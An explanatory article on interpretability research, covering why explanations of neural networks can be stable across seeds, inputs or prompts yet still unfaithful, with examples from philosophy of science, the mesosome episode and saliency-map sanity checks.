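# Explanations of neural networks that are stable across inputs, seeds or prompts and still wrong

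## What it means for an explanation of a model to be stable, and to be correct

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Training sets the numbers inside them, often billions, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Even the engineers who built a network usually cannot say how it arrives at a particular output. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. The explanations it produces include pictures of the parts of a photograph that influenced an answer, labels for internal components, and diagrams of the steps between input and output.

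Researchers rarely have a known right answer to check an explanation against, so they rely on indirect evidence. One common kind is getting the same explanation repeatedly. An explanation is stable, or consistent, if it stays the same when something that should not matter changes. A stable explanation can still be wrong, because to be correct, or faithful, it must describe what the model actually computes.

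### The parts of a model and the units of an explanation

A network consists of layers of simple elements called neurons. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each neuron influences those in later layers. Training adjusts the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. For each input, every neuron computes a number called its activation, so activations differ from one input to the next.

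The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mix of neurons, such as a lot of one, a little of another and a negative amount of a third. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. They turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One proposed reason is that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. This is still a hypothesis for large language models.

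Every explanation has an interpretive unit, which is whatever it describes as part of the model's computation. Suppose a network that classifies photographs outputs "car". A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph, perhaps the wheels, that a method rates as important for this output. The simplest methods calculate, for each pixel, how much the score for "car" would change if the pixel changed slightly. A labelled neuron is a smaller claim about the inside of the network. Researchers collect the photographs that activate one neuron most strongly, notice that they show cars, and name the neuron a car detector.

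A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, here whether the photograph contains a car. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each entry in the list is a latent, and one latent might be active for cars and little else. SAE training rewards accurate rewriting with few active latents, but it does not require the original model to use the same directions. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour. *Zoom In* describes a circuit in an image network that detects cars by combining wheel and window detectors.

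### Stable under what?

Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to changes that should not affect the result. The definition does not specify which changes those are, so anyone who calls an explanation stable also needs to say which changes they mean. Five kinds of change come up most often.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a stable result would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The image | Model and method | The saliency map picks out the wheels in one photograph after another |
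| The dataset | Model and method | Two separate photograph collections both suggest the label "car" for a neuron |
| The seed of the method | Model and data | Two SAEs, trained on the same activations, both contain a car latent |
| The seed of the model | Architecture, training data and method | Each newly trained network contains a circuit that builds cars from wheels and windows |
| The prompt | Model and the substance of the question | A language model gives the same reason for its answer however the user words the question |

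A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse because SAEs and probes, like the model, need training. Retraining the SAE tests the tool on the same model, while retraining the model changes what the tool has to explain.

Researchers disagree about what the second kind of test can show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many evaluations rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumption, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, rejects the requirement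 that such models receive the same explanation, because models with the same output can work quite differently inside. It requires only that a method give the same explanation when run again on the same model and input.

For seeds there is a standard measure of agreement. Barez and colleagues run a method *K* times with different seeds, write *F*ᵢ for the set of units found in run *i*, and compute

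$$
\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Align}(F_i, F_j)
$$

where Align is some measure of how similar two sets are. In words: compare every run with every other run, and take the average similarity. With three runs whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the agreement is 0.7. The choice of Align matters a good deal. For SAEs, researchers can pair each latent from one run with a partner from the other, so that the paired directions are as close as possible overall, and then measure how close they are.

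The formula depends on the model under study only through the sets *F*, and only if the method is sensitive to the model. A procedure that returned the same list of units for every network would score a perfect 1. Such units are stable artifacts, which recur because of the method, the data or the architecture rather than because the model computes with them.

### Correct about what?

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. This is the usual definition, but it is hard to apply because researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with a reasoning process. More recent work makes the idea testable through interventions, in which a researcher changes a value in the input or inside the model and observes the effect on the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws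 on a philosophical account of causal explanation in which the content of an explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if the explained state were different. A check on the explanation must therefore be able to refute it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally states a similar condition, that the importance scores in an explanation must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. It also requires the interventions to be fair. For instance, if researchers test a language model by masking words, the model should have been trained on masked text.

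*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test on an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses very well. In some pictures, its heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. If the heat maps were correct, the tag should matter to the classifier much more than the horse. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task hardly reacted when the tag was removed from the horse pictures, which was consistent with its own heat maps, centred on horse and rider.

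Correctness is most often confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, the heat map on the source tag was correct but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They suggest that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all, and give the example of a judge who sees one alongside a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

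An explanation can also be useful without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and distrusting the others, even though every highlight would be wrong about what the model relied on.

Predictive accuracy, whether the model's or the explanation's, doesn't show that an explanation is correct either. The horse classifier and the neural network both did very well on the standard test while relying on different things. An explanation can also be a simpler model that reproduces the original's outputs, but Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms. Similarly, a probe that detects cars with high accuracy shows that the information is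 present in the activations, but later layers may never use it.

Researchers have no single accepted measure of correctness, and two popular ones for saliency maps and similar explanations can disagree about which explanation is better. Sufficiency tests whether the output stays the same when only the marked parts of the input are kept, and comprehensiveness tests whether it changes when the marked parts are deleted. Suppose a network answers "car" whenever a photograph shows two wheels or two windows, and take a photograph with exactly two of each. A map that marks both wheels does well on sufficiency, because the wheels alone produce "car", but badly on comprehensiveness, because the windows still produce "car" after the wheels are deleted. A map that marks one wheel and one window does badly on sufficiency but well on comprehensiveness, because neither the marked pair nor the pair left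 after deletion is enough for "car".

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures and between each of them and a third. In their view, all three measures express the same requirement, which leaves open which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some of these choices. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise treats every available test as a proxy that captures some aspects of faithfulness and may miss others.

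### Whether there is one true explanation

If measures of correctness depend on purpose, perhaps correctness does too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this position outright and holds that there is no single correct explanation of a neural network. An explanation, on this view, is a simplified stand-in for the model, and its job is to answer questions about the model. A researcher chooses which questions count (a distribution μ), what form an explanation may take (a set of candidates, such as all circuits or all probes), and how to score a wrong answer (a distance *D*). The error of a candidate explanation *e* is then

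$$
L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts}\big) \right]
$$

that is, the average gap between what the model does and what the explanation implies it will do. A typical question is "What would the output be if this neuron's activation were zero?"

Under this view, an explanation is wrong to the extent that it yields false predictions about what the model will do. Once the researcher has fixed the three choices, how well an explanation does is a fact about the model. Correctness also becomes a matter of degree, which Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged on other grounds. They argued that any explanation simplifies, so it will deviate from the model somewhere, and a search for counterexamples will always find some. Researchers could choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*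 concedes this and asks them to declare their choices, so that readers can at least see what an explanation was tested on.

Realists instead hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the correct explanation names it. They still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. An explanation is identifiable if such evidence exists, so that no rival fits equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most explanations researchers currently look for are not identifiable. The disagreement between the two camps makes little practical difference to judging stability, because both would reject an explanation that predicted the wrong effect of removing the source tag.

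### How the two come apart

An edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph, is a simple example of stability without correctness. Its output for a given photograph is the same whatever the model's weights, because it doesn't use the model. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this output looks strikingly like the maps from some saliency methods.

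Explanations that vary across inputs and are still correct get less attention. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, each feature has the same importance for every input. In a neural network, a feature's importance can change from one input to the next. The network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied recognised ships by the wheelhouse in some pictures and by the sails or the bow in others, so the heat maps correctly differed between pictures. Averaging them gives a tidier result, a bright spot in the centre of the image, which holds for ships in general but doesn't show what the network used to recognise the ship in a particular picture.

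Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to retrieve the name paired with "pie". Earlier studies, mostly with two or three such pairs, found that models do this by position: they locate the second clause and take the name from it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) lengthened the list to twenty groups. Position still determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour. There the models also relied on two other mechanisms, one that finds the name through its partner "pie" and one that follows a direct pointer to the name. A description combining all three matched the models' predictions with 95 per cent agreement. This description holds across the nine models tested, but only because it includes how the mix of mechanisms changes with position. The position-only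 account had looked stable because earlier studies had not varied the length of the list enough.

Circuits show the same variation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of familiar tasks and searched for a circuit in each variant. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant still accounted for the model's behaviour on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither. The usual search procedure cannot reveal this, because it averages over all the examples and returns one circuit. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a retrieval task like the one above, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on retrieval, where 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance.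 The circuit found on addition alone had scored −0.17 on retrieval. The single circuit was largely a blend of two mechanisms, but this could not be inferred from its good scores.

An explanation can also vary when the model's mechanism stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied a task in which a model copies a sequence, and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. The search for circuits returned circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation.

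## The argument from agreement to correctness

Researchers who cite agreement in support of an explanation seldom spell out the reasoning, but it usually has this form:

1. The unit recurred when the image, the seed or the wording changed.
2. An artifact would probably not have recurred.
3. So the unit is probably real, meaning that the model computes with it.

The first premise is an observation that anyone can check by repeating the analysis. The second premise, which causes most of the problems, is a claim about how artifacts behave, and the observation cannot establish it. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that usually go unstated, that a real unit would probably recur and that the unit was not very unlikely to be real in the first place. The first assumption can fail because correct explanations sometimes vary.

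### Independent means of detection

The strongest case for inferring correctness from agreement comes from the philosophy of science. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring it. He argues that scientists in many fields use robustness to tell the real from the illusory. In an everyday example, we see and feel the edges of a table in the same place, and few illusions could mislead both senses in the same way. Philosophers sometimes call this a no-miracles argument. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014) gives the rationale that different and independent means of observation would be highly unlikely to give the same wrong outcome.

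Wimsatt supports the idea with a formula from reliability engineering. Suppose there are *m* ways of reaching a result, each fails with probability *p*₀, and the failures are independent. Then

$$
P(\text{all } m \text{ fail}) = p_0^{\,m}
$$

Three independent methods that are each wrong one time in ten will all be wrong together only one time in a thousand. A chain of reasoning, by contrast, fails if any step fails, so ten steps that are each 90 per cent reliable all succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. Wimsatt concludes that a result with several independent supports is more secure than its strongest support alone.

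Besides agreement between methods, Wimsatt requires a full analysis to establish the conditions under which the result holds and explain the cases where it fails. The methods must also be sensitive to what they measure. For this he draws on the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who wanted different measures of one trait to agree, with some assurance that the agreement was not merely due to insensitivity to the trait. The edge detector would pass the test of agreement but fail the test of sensitivity, because its output does not depend on the model.

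The formula holds only if the failures are independent, and Wimsatt regards mistakes about independence as one of the most important problems for this way of reasoning. His main example is the controversy over group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups over others as well as some individuals over others. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, with mostly different simplifying assumptions, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

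Wade re-examined the models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three of the five, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each on its own weakened group selection. One, in effect, let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributes it to shared habits of simplification, especially treating a group as a mere collection of individuals. Because the twelve models had so many assumptions in common, their agreement about group selection was closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

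### From robust explanations to faithful ones

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a version of the argument to neural networks. They want researchers to evaluate models with explanations as well as test scores, which they say requires explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Without robustness, they argue, several explanations of the same behaviour can coexist, each with different implications for whether the model is reasoning properly. They consider it reasonable to expect that a robust explanation should help to uncover a faithful one, and that whatever robust explanations have in common should reveal something about the behaviour itself. As direct support, they cite one earlier study that found robustness to be an effective criterion, and they acknowledge that stability may vary with the measure of faithfulness.

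Their own example shows where the step can fail. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender, and it chooses the masculine "El doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice and want to know whether the model assumed that the doctor was a man because of the profession. Now suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron is active for exactly the sentences about doctors, which are also exactly the sentences about men. "Doctor neuron" and "male neuron" are then equally good labels, but only the first would mean that the model is biased. Collecting more sentences of the same kind will confirm both labels. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could distinguish between them.

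Lee and colleagues accept this, and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. Elsewhere they use the word more broadly, to require that an explanation also hold for inputs unlike the training data. Inferring faithfulness from robustness is much safer under that definition, because it includes a test that one of the two labels would fail, which agreement between reruns on similar data does not. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against their three standards. Probing is the only one they rate as reproducible without reservation, and they give it only a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction.

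### Ten runs out of ten

A numerical example shows how much the second premise matters. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model contains a certain unit, and trains ten SAEs on the model's activations with ten different seeds. There are three possibilities:

- The unit is real, and each run finds it with probability 0.9.
- The unit is a noise artifact, an accident of the random choices in a run, and each run finds it with probability 0.1.
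- The unit is a shared-bias artifact, caused by something that all the runs have in common, such as the training data or the design of the SAE. Each run finds it with probability 0.95.

Before the first run, the researcher gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. All the numbers are invented, but they are not extreme. If all ten runs find the unit, Bayes' rule gives

$$
P(\text{real} \mid 10 \text{ of } 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.1^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.95^{10}} \approx 0.54
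$$

To find the probability of "real" after ten successes, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of ten successes under that possibility, then divide the result for "real" by the sum of the results. The table shows how the three probabilities change as more runs agree.

| Agreeing runs | Real unit | Noise artifact | Shared-bias artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
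| 1 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.60 | below 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.54 | below 0.001 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.40 | below 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.88 |

The first two runs provide almost all the useful evidence, because they nearly rule out noise. After that, each agreeing run slightly favours the shared-bias artifact, which recurs a little more reliably than the real unit. From the thirteenth run on, the artifact is the more likely explanation. If nine runs out of ten found the unit, the probability that it is real would be 0.71, higher than if all ten had found it.

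The decline depends on giving the shared-bias artifact a recurrence probability of 0.95. If that probability were 0.9, the same as for the real unit, further runs would not lower the probability that the unit is real, but they could never raise it above two thirds.

An artifact turns up in all ten runs with probability about 0.30, because one that has already turned up several times is almost certainly of the kind that keeps turning up. A researcher could easily miss this by treating the runs as independent. Averaged over the two kinds of artifact, the chance that an artifact turns up in a single run is 0.525. The researcher would then calculate the chance that it turns up in all ten as 0.525¹⁰, or about 0.0016, and wrongly conclude that the unit is real with probability 0.995.

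The philosopher Elliott Sober has described a form of independence that would make agreement valuable as evidence. Stegenga explains it using witnesses in a review of the book *Seeing Things*. Two minimally reliable witnesses who agree on a claim provide stronger evidence than either alone if their reports are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. In the example, the runs meet this condition if the unit is real, but not if it is an artifact, because the success of one run then makes the success of the next more likely. A rerun with a new seed provides more evidence than asking the same witness twice, which adds none, but less than asking a second witness.

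Agreement across runs can make it likely that a unit is real if shared-bias artifacts are rare. With starting probabilities of 0.5 for a real unit, 0.49 for noise and 0.01 for shared bias, ten agreeing runs would give a probability of 0.97 that the unit is real. The argument therefore depends on how common such artifacts are, and the ten runs provide almost no information about that.

A result from a method that does not share the SAEs' bias is more informative than any number of further SAEs with new seeds. Suppose that, after the ten SAEs, the researcher tries such a method, which would find the unit with probability 0.9 if it is real but only 0.1 if it is an artifact. The probability that the unit is real rises from 0.54 to 0.91 if the method finds it, and falls to 0.11 if it doesn't.

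### What averaging removes

Statisticians describe the same problem in terms of bias and variance. Suppose that run *i* yields an estimate of some quantity, such as the importance of a unit, and that the estimate is the sum of the true value *t*, an error *b* that is the same in every run, and a random error *n*ᵢ that differs between runs. The random errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². If a researcher averages *K* runs, the expected squared error is

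$$
\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{average} - t)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}
$$

With a bias of *b* = 2 and a standard deviation across seeds of σ = 3, a single run has an expected squared error of 13. Averaging nine runs reduces this to 5, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 4, but no number of runs can bring it below 4. Researchers can estimate σ from the spread between runs, but not *b*. Averaging over seeds therefore reduces only the part of the error that depends on the seed.

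Wimsatt gives an example of this from satellite photographs of Mars. To sharpen a faint image, engineers combine many pictures. Random noise falls in different places and averages out, while the planet stays in place and becomes clearer. But the procedure also erased Deimos, a moon of Mars, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists could restore it only because they knew it was there and could adjust the processing to look for it. A speck of dirt on the lens, by contrast, would have stayed in place from picture to picture and come out as sharply as the planet.

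### The mesosome

Biologists had a similar experience with the mesosome, a structure they thought they had found inside bacteria. In the 1950s and 1960s, electron microscopists in many laboratories saw this bag-shaped fold of membrane in certain bacteria. Nobody knew for certain what it did, but it fitted a theory of the time that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by a microscopist who worked in Amsterdam, mesosomes often appeared in contact with the cell's DNA, and the head of his laboratory took such pictures as support for the theory.

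Living cells can't be viewed under an electron microscope, so microscopists usually treated them with chemicals called fixatives to hold their contents in place, then cut them into thin slices. Nanninga, in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that around 1967 he began to use another technique, freeze-fracture, in which cells are frozen and cracked open. He found no mesosomes in cells prepared this way, but they appeared when he treated the cells with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing, which suggested that the fixative caused them. People at conferences reacted to his results with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, and in his 1971 paper he advised only "some care" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed cells. Microbiologists gave up the mesosome in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

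An artifact like this can still vary with real differences between cells. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that cells of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* treated with diaphorin, a natural compound that harms them, often contained structures resembling mesosomes, which were not conspicuous in untreated cells. The paper treats mesosomes as artifacts of fixation and takes the difference as a sign that the compound had altered the cell membrane.

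Philosophers disagree about what the episode shows. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against robustness. For some fifteen years, microscopists had wrongly taken pictures of specimens prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes. He maintained that they also did not use robustness to settle conflicts between observations, and that their reasoning was circular because they judged experiments by whether the results were the expected ones. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, answered that experimenters did use robust reasoning to refute the mesosome, or at least could have.

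Hudson (1999) rejected Culp's account in *Mesosomes*. He argued that microbiologists reached their verdict by what he calls reliable process reasoning, relying on the most trustworthy method available rather than on the number of methods that agree. He later extended this position in *Seeing Things* and objected that nobody has made clear what independence means.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a different technique. Microscopists had many recipes for preparing a specimen, and several of them produced mesosomes. If mesosomes are artifacts, as microbiologists later concluded, those recipes shared a source of error in the fixatives, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent recipes would have been. Nanninga's comparison was informative because it varied the fixative. Culp can count this as robustness analysis, since Wimsatt's version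 requires scientists to find out when and why a result fails. The comparison also fits Hudson's account if microbiologists had separate reasons to trust unfixed cells more.

Stegenga concludes that robustness reasoning is useful but fallible. He objects that scientists who followed Hudson's rule would throw away evidence. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2 per cent, while ten large studies of a less reliable design find that it raises the risk by 1 per cent. It seems right that a doctor should not ignore the ten studies, although they might share a flaw in their design, in which case they deserve less weight than ten independent findings would. Hudson's rule is also hard to apply to neural networks because it requires a method with a known record of reliability, which is difficult to establish without known right answers.

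### Which errors repetition can detect

In interpretability, explanations can share an error for several reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, and repeating the analysis addresses only one of them well.

Repetition can expose estimation error, which covers variation between seeds, datasets and settings, as well as chance findings. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a correlation with positive film reviews, and counts a neuron as a finding if a correlation that strong would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if none of the neurons is related to film reviews, about 50 will pass. About 50 will also pass on a new collection of reviews, but only two or three of the original neurons are likely to be among them. Repetition exposes the error because the data are new. If the researcher repeats the calculation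 on the original reviews, the same 50 neurons will pass every time.

Under misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly. Someone who fits a straight line to the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1 will get almost the same line, *y* = *x* − 1/6, from every large sample. The line is stable but wrong at nearly every point. At *x* = 0, for example, it gives −1/6 instead of 0. The error that remains after fitting reveals the problem, but comparing fitted lines does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting this error alongside the explanation.

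A mismatch between measurement and claim is harder to notice because the measurement may be accurate. For example, a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the concept the probe detects, and rerunning the probe with new seeds only measures its accuracy again. For many such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends null models, such as a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how well the probe does when the model has learned nothing.

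The fourth failure, which the paper describes as the most fundamental, is non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper illustrates it with a very small model. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal nodes *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either node alone is enough to produce it. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. *A* alone passes, as do *B* alone and the two together. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but doesn't decide between *A* and *B*.

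In this case, whether repeated runs expose the tie depends on how the search procedure breaks it. If it chooses at random, about half the runs will return *A* and half *B*, and the researcher will notice that they disagree. If it always examines *A* first and stops when it finds a circuit that works, every run will return *A* because of the order of the search.

The right additional interventions can distinguish between the tied explanations. If the researcher forces *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The interventions to try are obvious in this model. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding interventions that separate the rival explanations remains an open problem.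 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises researchers who lack such interventions to report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method happened to return.

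## The same kind of map on every image: saliency methods that ignore the model

Guided Backpropagation, a saliency method from 2014, produces the same kind of map for one photograph after another, with crisp outlines of the main object against a plain background. In 2018 two groups of researchers showed that these outlines come largely from the photograph itself and depend very little on the layers that distinguish between classes, even though the maps look like a sensible account of what the network used. A thousand such maps are weak evidence about a model, because the method would produce much the same maps for many different models.

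### How the maps are computed

Researchers call the simplest kind of saliency map, which shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, a gradient map. Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum over one patch at a time. A rectifier, or ReLU, follows each sum. It passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Once the network has processed the image, the method works backwards:

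1. Give the score for the chosen class the value 1 and every other score the value 0.
2. Send these values to the layer below. Each neuron there adds up the values of the neurons it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weights.
3. At each ReLU, keep the value if the neuron was active on this image, and otherwise replace it with zero.
4. Continue down to the pixels. The values that arrive there are the map.

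Guided Backpropagation changes only the third step, where it also replaces every negative value with zero. Suppose the value *R* arrives at a neuron with activation *a*. The two methods pass on

$$
\text{gradient: } \mathbf{1}[a>0]\,R \qquad\qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation: } \mathbf{1}[a>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R
$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A negative *R* means that the neuron's activity lowers the score for the class, so Guided Backpropagation drops this kind of evidence at every layer.

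For example, suppose a network has two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both equal to 1, and two neurons, *A* = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *B* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), both active. The score for "cat" is 3*A* − 2*B* and the score for "dog" is *A* − 4*B*. The gradient map is (4, −5) for "cat" and (−2, −5) for "dog", which correctly shows that brightening the first pixel raises the "cat" score and lowers the "dog" score. Guided Backpropagation ignores *B*, because *B* counts against both classes, and returns (6, −3) for "cat" and (2, −1) for "dog". The second map is a third of the first, and software normally rescales maps before displaying them, so the two would look identical to a user.

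### The randomization tests of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that do not require knowing the correct map. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. In cascading randomization, they started at the layer nearest the output and worked down, randomizing each layer and recomputing the maps after each step, until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. If a method describes the model, its map should change when the weights are randomized.

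They ran the test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also ran it on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness patterns patch by patch, and the other measure compares the directions of local edges.

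In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing why a digit counts as a 3.

| Method | How it makes the map | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sends the class score back to the pixels | Passed |
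| Grad-CAM | Stops at the last convolutional layer, weights each filter's activations by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part of the sum | Passed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply the image by the gradient, or by an average of gradients between a blank image and the real one | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Drops negative values on the way back | Failed |
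| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Failed |

The result in the middle row depends heavily on the measure. On a photograph of a bird, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird after several stages of randomization, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explained that the bird stays visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, which reproduces the image's structure in the map whatever the gradient is.

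Adebayo et al. (2018) overstated the failure of Guided Backpropagation when they reported that its maps did not change at all, however much of the network they randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traced part of this result to a bug in the code, which had kept the maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was randomized. This narrower failure is still serious because the last layer produces the class scores.

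Adebayo and colleagues also explained why such maps can resemble an edge detector's output. They took a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so a line appears on the map even if the filter is untrained. The lines also tend to fall on the object that matches the network's prediction, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that people may take this as confirmation that the map explains the prediction.

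### How Guided Backpropagation copies the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, whichever class the user asks about.

With many random filters, Guided Backpropagation produces a copy of the image. For any patch of the image, about half of the filters are active because their weights resemble the patch more than its negative. These filters otherwise differ at random, so averaging their weights cancels the differences and leaves something that looks like the patch. In the ordinary gradient, roughly half of the active filters receive a negative value from the layer above, and the positive and negative halves cancel to leave noise. Guided Backpropagation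 deletes the negative half, which leaves a copy of each patch and so of the whole image.

The copying works in practice because the patches are small. For a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When Nie and colleagues used a fully connected network, where every neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 neurons gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

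Training makes the method look better. Filters in a trained network respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and ignore patches without them. The map therefore keeps outlines and leaves out smooth backgrounds, which Nie and colleagues call partial recovery of the image. To find out which layers do the filtering, they kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used image network, and compared trained with random weights in the layers after them. The maps were almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

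These maps contain some information about the model, since they show which parts of the image get through its early filters. But they reveal almost nothing about why the network classified an image as a panda, which is what users usually want to know.

### Why passing back only positive relevance loses the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in a family of methods that includes several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods treat the class score as relevance and divide it among the neurons, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Under a common rule, each neuron passes its relevance only to the neurons in the layer below that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions.

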